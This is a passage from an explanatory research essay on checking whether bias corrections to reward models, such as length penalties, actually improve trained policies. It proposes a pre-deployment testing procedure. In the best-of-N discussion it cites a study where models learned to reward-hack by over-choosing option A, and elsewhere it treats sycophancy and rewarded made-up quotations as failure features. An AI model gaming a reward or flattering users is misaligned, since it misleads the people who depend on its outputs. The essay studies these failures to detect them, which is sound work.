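The theorem rules out a guarantee, but fixed tests can still be useful, and the bad cases may be rare. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose work Lamparth and colleagues summarize, trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding poor reward models, but models with similar accuracy still gave substantially different results.

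The theorem also depends on a mismatch between the audit examples and the starting policy. If the examples are the starting policy's own answers and the designer knows β, the designer can estimate both trained policies without training either. The designer weights each answer by exp(r/β) for one policy and exp(r′/β) for the other, then compares the weighted averages. This method fails when training favours answers that the starting policy almost never gives, because a sample will probably contain none of them.

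Tests that compare only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Suppose two answers score 2 and 0, the starting policy gives them equally often, and β is 1. The trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. If a correction happens to halve all the scores, the ranking is unchanged but that share drops to 73%. Training then has less effect on every feature, and a designer could mistake that for the removal of a bias.

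### What has to be measured instead

A second theorem shows that the designer can determine the outcome from the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature for both trained policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these averages. The theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. It assumes that the designer has a correct list of spurious features and a way to measure the true reward on new answers, both of which are hard to obtain.

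The training experiment shows how much the second assumption matters. A designer who took MMLU accuracy as the true reward would have seen it go from 0.61 to 0.62 as λ rose to 8, a change within the noise. The designer would have classed the same policies as neutral substitution and missed the 15-point loss on open questions.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel each other out, as in paired tests. The last row of the experiment's table partly guards against this by comparing confidence on right and wrong answers.

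Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to confirm a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for calibration and projection the evidence comes from the best-of-N retests. Another twelve reported better results after optimization but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized policy's answers.

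This finding shows only that evidence is missing, and many of the corrections may work well. In one of the twelve, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on extra answer pairs designed to separate length from content. The resulting policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from about 19% to 37%, and its answers were shorter. Only a large undetected drawback would outweigh this improvement, but nobody has looked for one.

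### A procedure before deployment

The recommendations in Lamparth and colleagues can be put in the order in which a designer would carry them out:

1. Before training, write down the declaration, a measure of the true reward and a list of other features that shouldn't change. The measure must be independent of the reward model, because a judge with the same instructions is likely to share its mistakes.
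2. Starting from the same policy, train once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and repeat both with several random seeds.
3. Compare the true reward and every listed feature in the answers that the two sets of policies give to new prompts.
4. Report how widely the reward model's scores spread before and after the correction.
5. Repeat the comparison with a starting policy from another model family. If the correction was estimated from data, also estimate it again from a different source, such as human judgements instead of AI ones.
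6. If the true reward falls, try weaker versions. If one of them does better than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

The length penalty rests on the declaration that extra words make no difference when the content is the same. TriviaQA accuracy can serve as one measure of the true reward, though a real chatbot would also need a measure of completeness, since the penalty may cut useful detail. The list should include confidence, refusals, formatting and sycophancy. Sycophancy belongs there because Lamparth and colleagues also found that, among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter. A reward for brevity could therefore favour sycophancy, but it didn't noticeably do so in the training experiment, where the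 share of answers that the model changed under pushback showed no consistent trend.

On the published figures, a penalty with λ = 8 fails at step 3, and λ = 4 is undecided. Accuracy was 0.56 with no penalty, 0.52 at λ = 4 and 0.41 at λ = 8, so no setting tried so far beats leaving the reward unchanged. Step 6 would be to try smaller values, such as 1 and 2. Nobody has carried out step 5 for this penalty, so the result may not hold for a different starting policy.

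This test takes a moderate amount of compute for a small model. The experiment took twelve training runs, each on a single GPU, and a second starting policy would double that number. Extra seeds would probably reduce uncertainty more than extra test questions. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for one run's accuracy is about 3 points, but the interval across the four runs at λ = 8 was more than 11 points either way. For a frontier model, several full training runs per correction would be expensive, so a designer would probably have to rely on short runs or smaller models, whose results might not carry over.

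Best-of-N selection takes less compute than training. The retests needed about 84,000 answers to the test prompts, which the researchers could reuse for every reward model and correction. But selection can only find behaviour that the starting policy already shows. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on maths questions with a pattern in the position of the right answer. Many of them came to choose option A too often, even on a test with random positions, and the models' habits before this training did not fully explain the bias. A sensible compromise is to discard bad corrections with best-of-N and do training runs only for the rest.

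### The list of features is a declaration too

Passing this procedure shows that the listed features didn't take over from the corrected one, but it doesn't test features outside the list. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026) of the reward model from their training experiment. The audit found that the model rewarded made-up quotations attributed to a named official and triple spaces between words, which few designers would think to list. Another AI judge rated both unfavorably.

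Automated searches of this kind can add features to the list, but they usually run on fixed examples, so the designer must still measure each new feature after training. Running such a search on the answers of the two trained policies would be more direct. For instance, the feature-finding method of Movva and colleagues could describe how the penalized policy's answers differ from the other policy's. Testing more features produces more false alarms, so the designer must correct for the number of features, as Zang and colleagues did for their paired tests.

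Calling a feature spurious also declares it irrelevant, and this declaration can be wrong in the same ways as the original one. For example, a model's stated confidence should not affect how the reward model scores a wrong answer, but it should rise when the model becomes more accurate. A correction that raised both accuracy and stated confidence would count as a success with side effects, even though the designer should want the rise in confidence. In that case, the better feature to list is the gap between confidence and accuracy.

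Length is also hard to classify. It counts as relevant under the definition that Lamparth and colleagues use when it carries real information, so the scheme then ignores any shift onto it. They answer that anyone who corrects for a feature has already declared it spurious, whether or not it is. If a company wants short answers because users read them on a phone, brevity is part of the true reward, and the 34-token drop in length in the experiment has some value to weigh against the lost accuracy.

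A mistake in the list has limited consequences if the measure of true reward is good. If the designer removed confidence from the list, the result at λ = 8 would change from harmful substitution to overcorrection, but accuracy would still have fallen by 15 points and the penalty would still fail. If accuracy had risen, a missing feature could cause a side effect to go unnoticed. A poor measure of true reward can reverse the verdict, as MMLU nearly did, so a designer with a limited budget should spend it first on measuring true reward.
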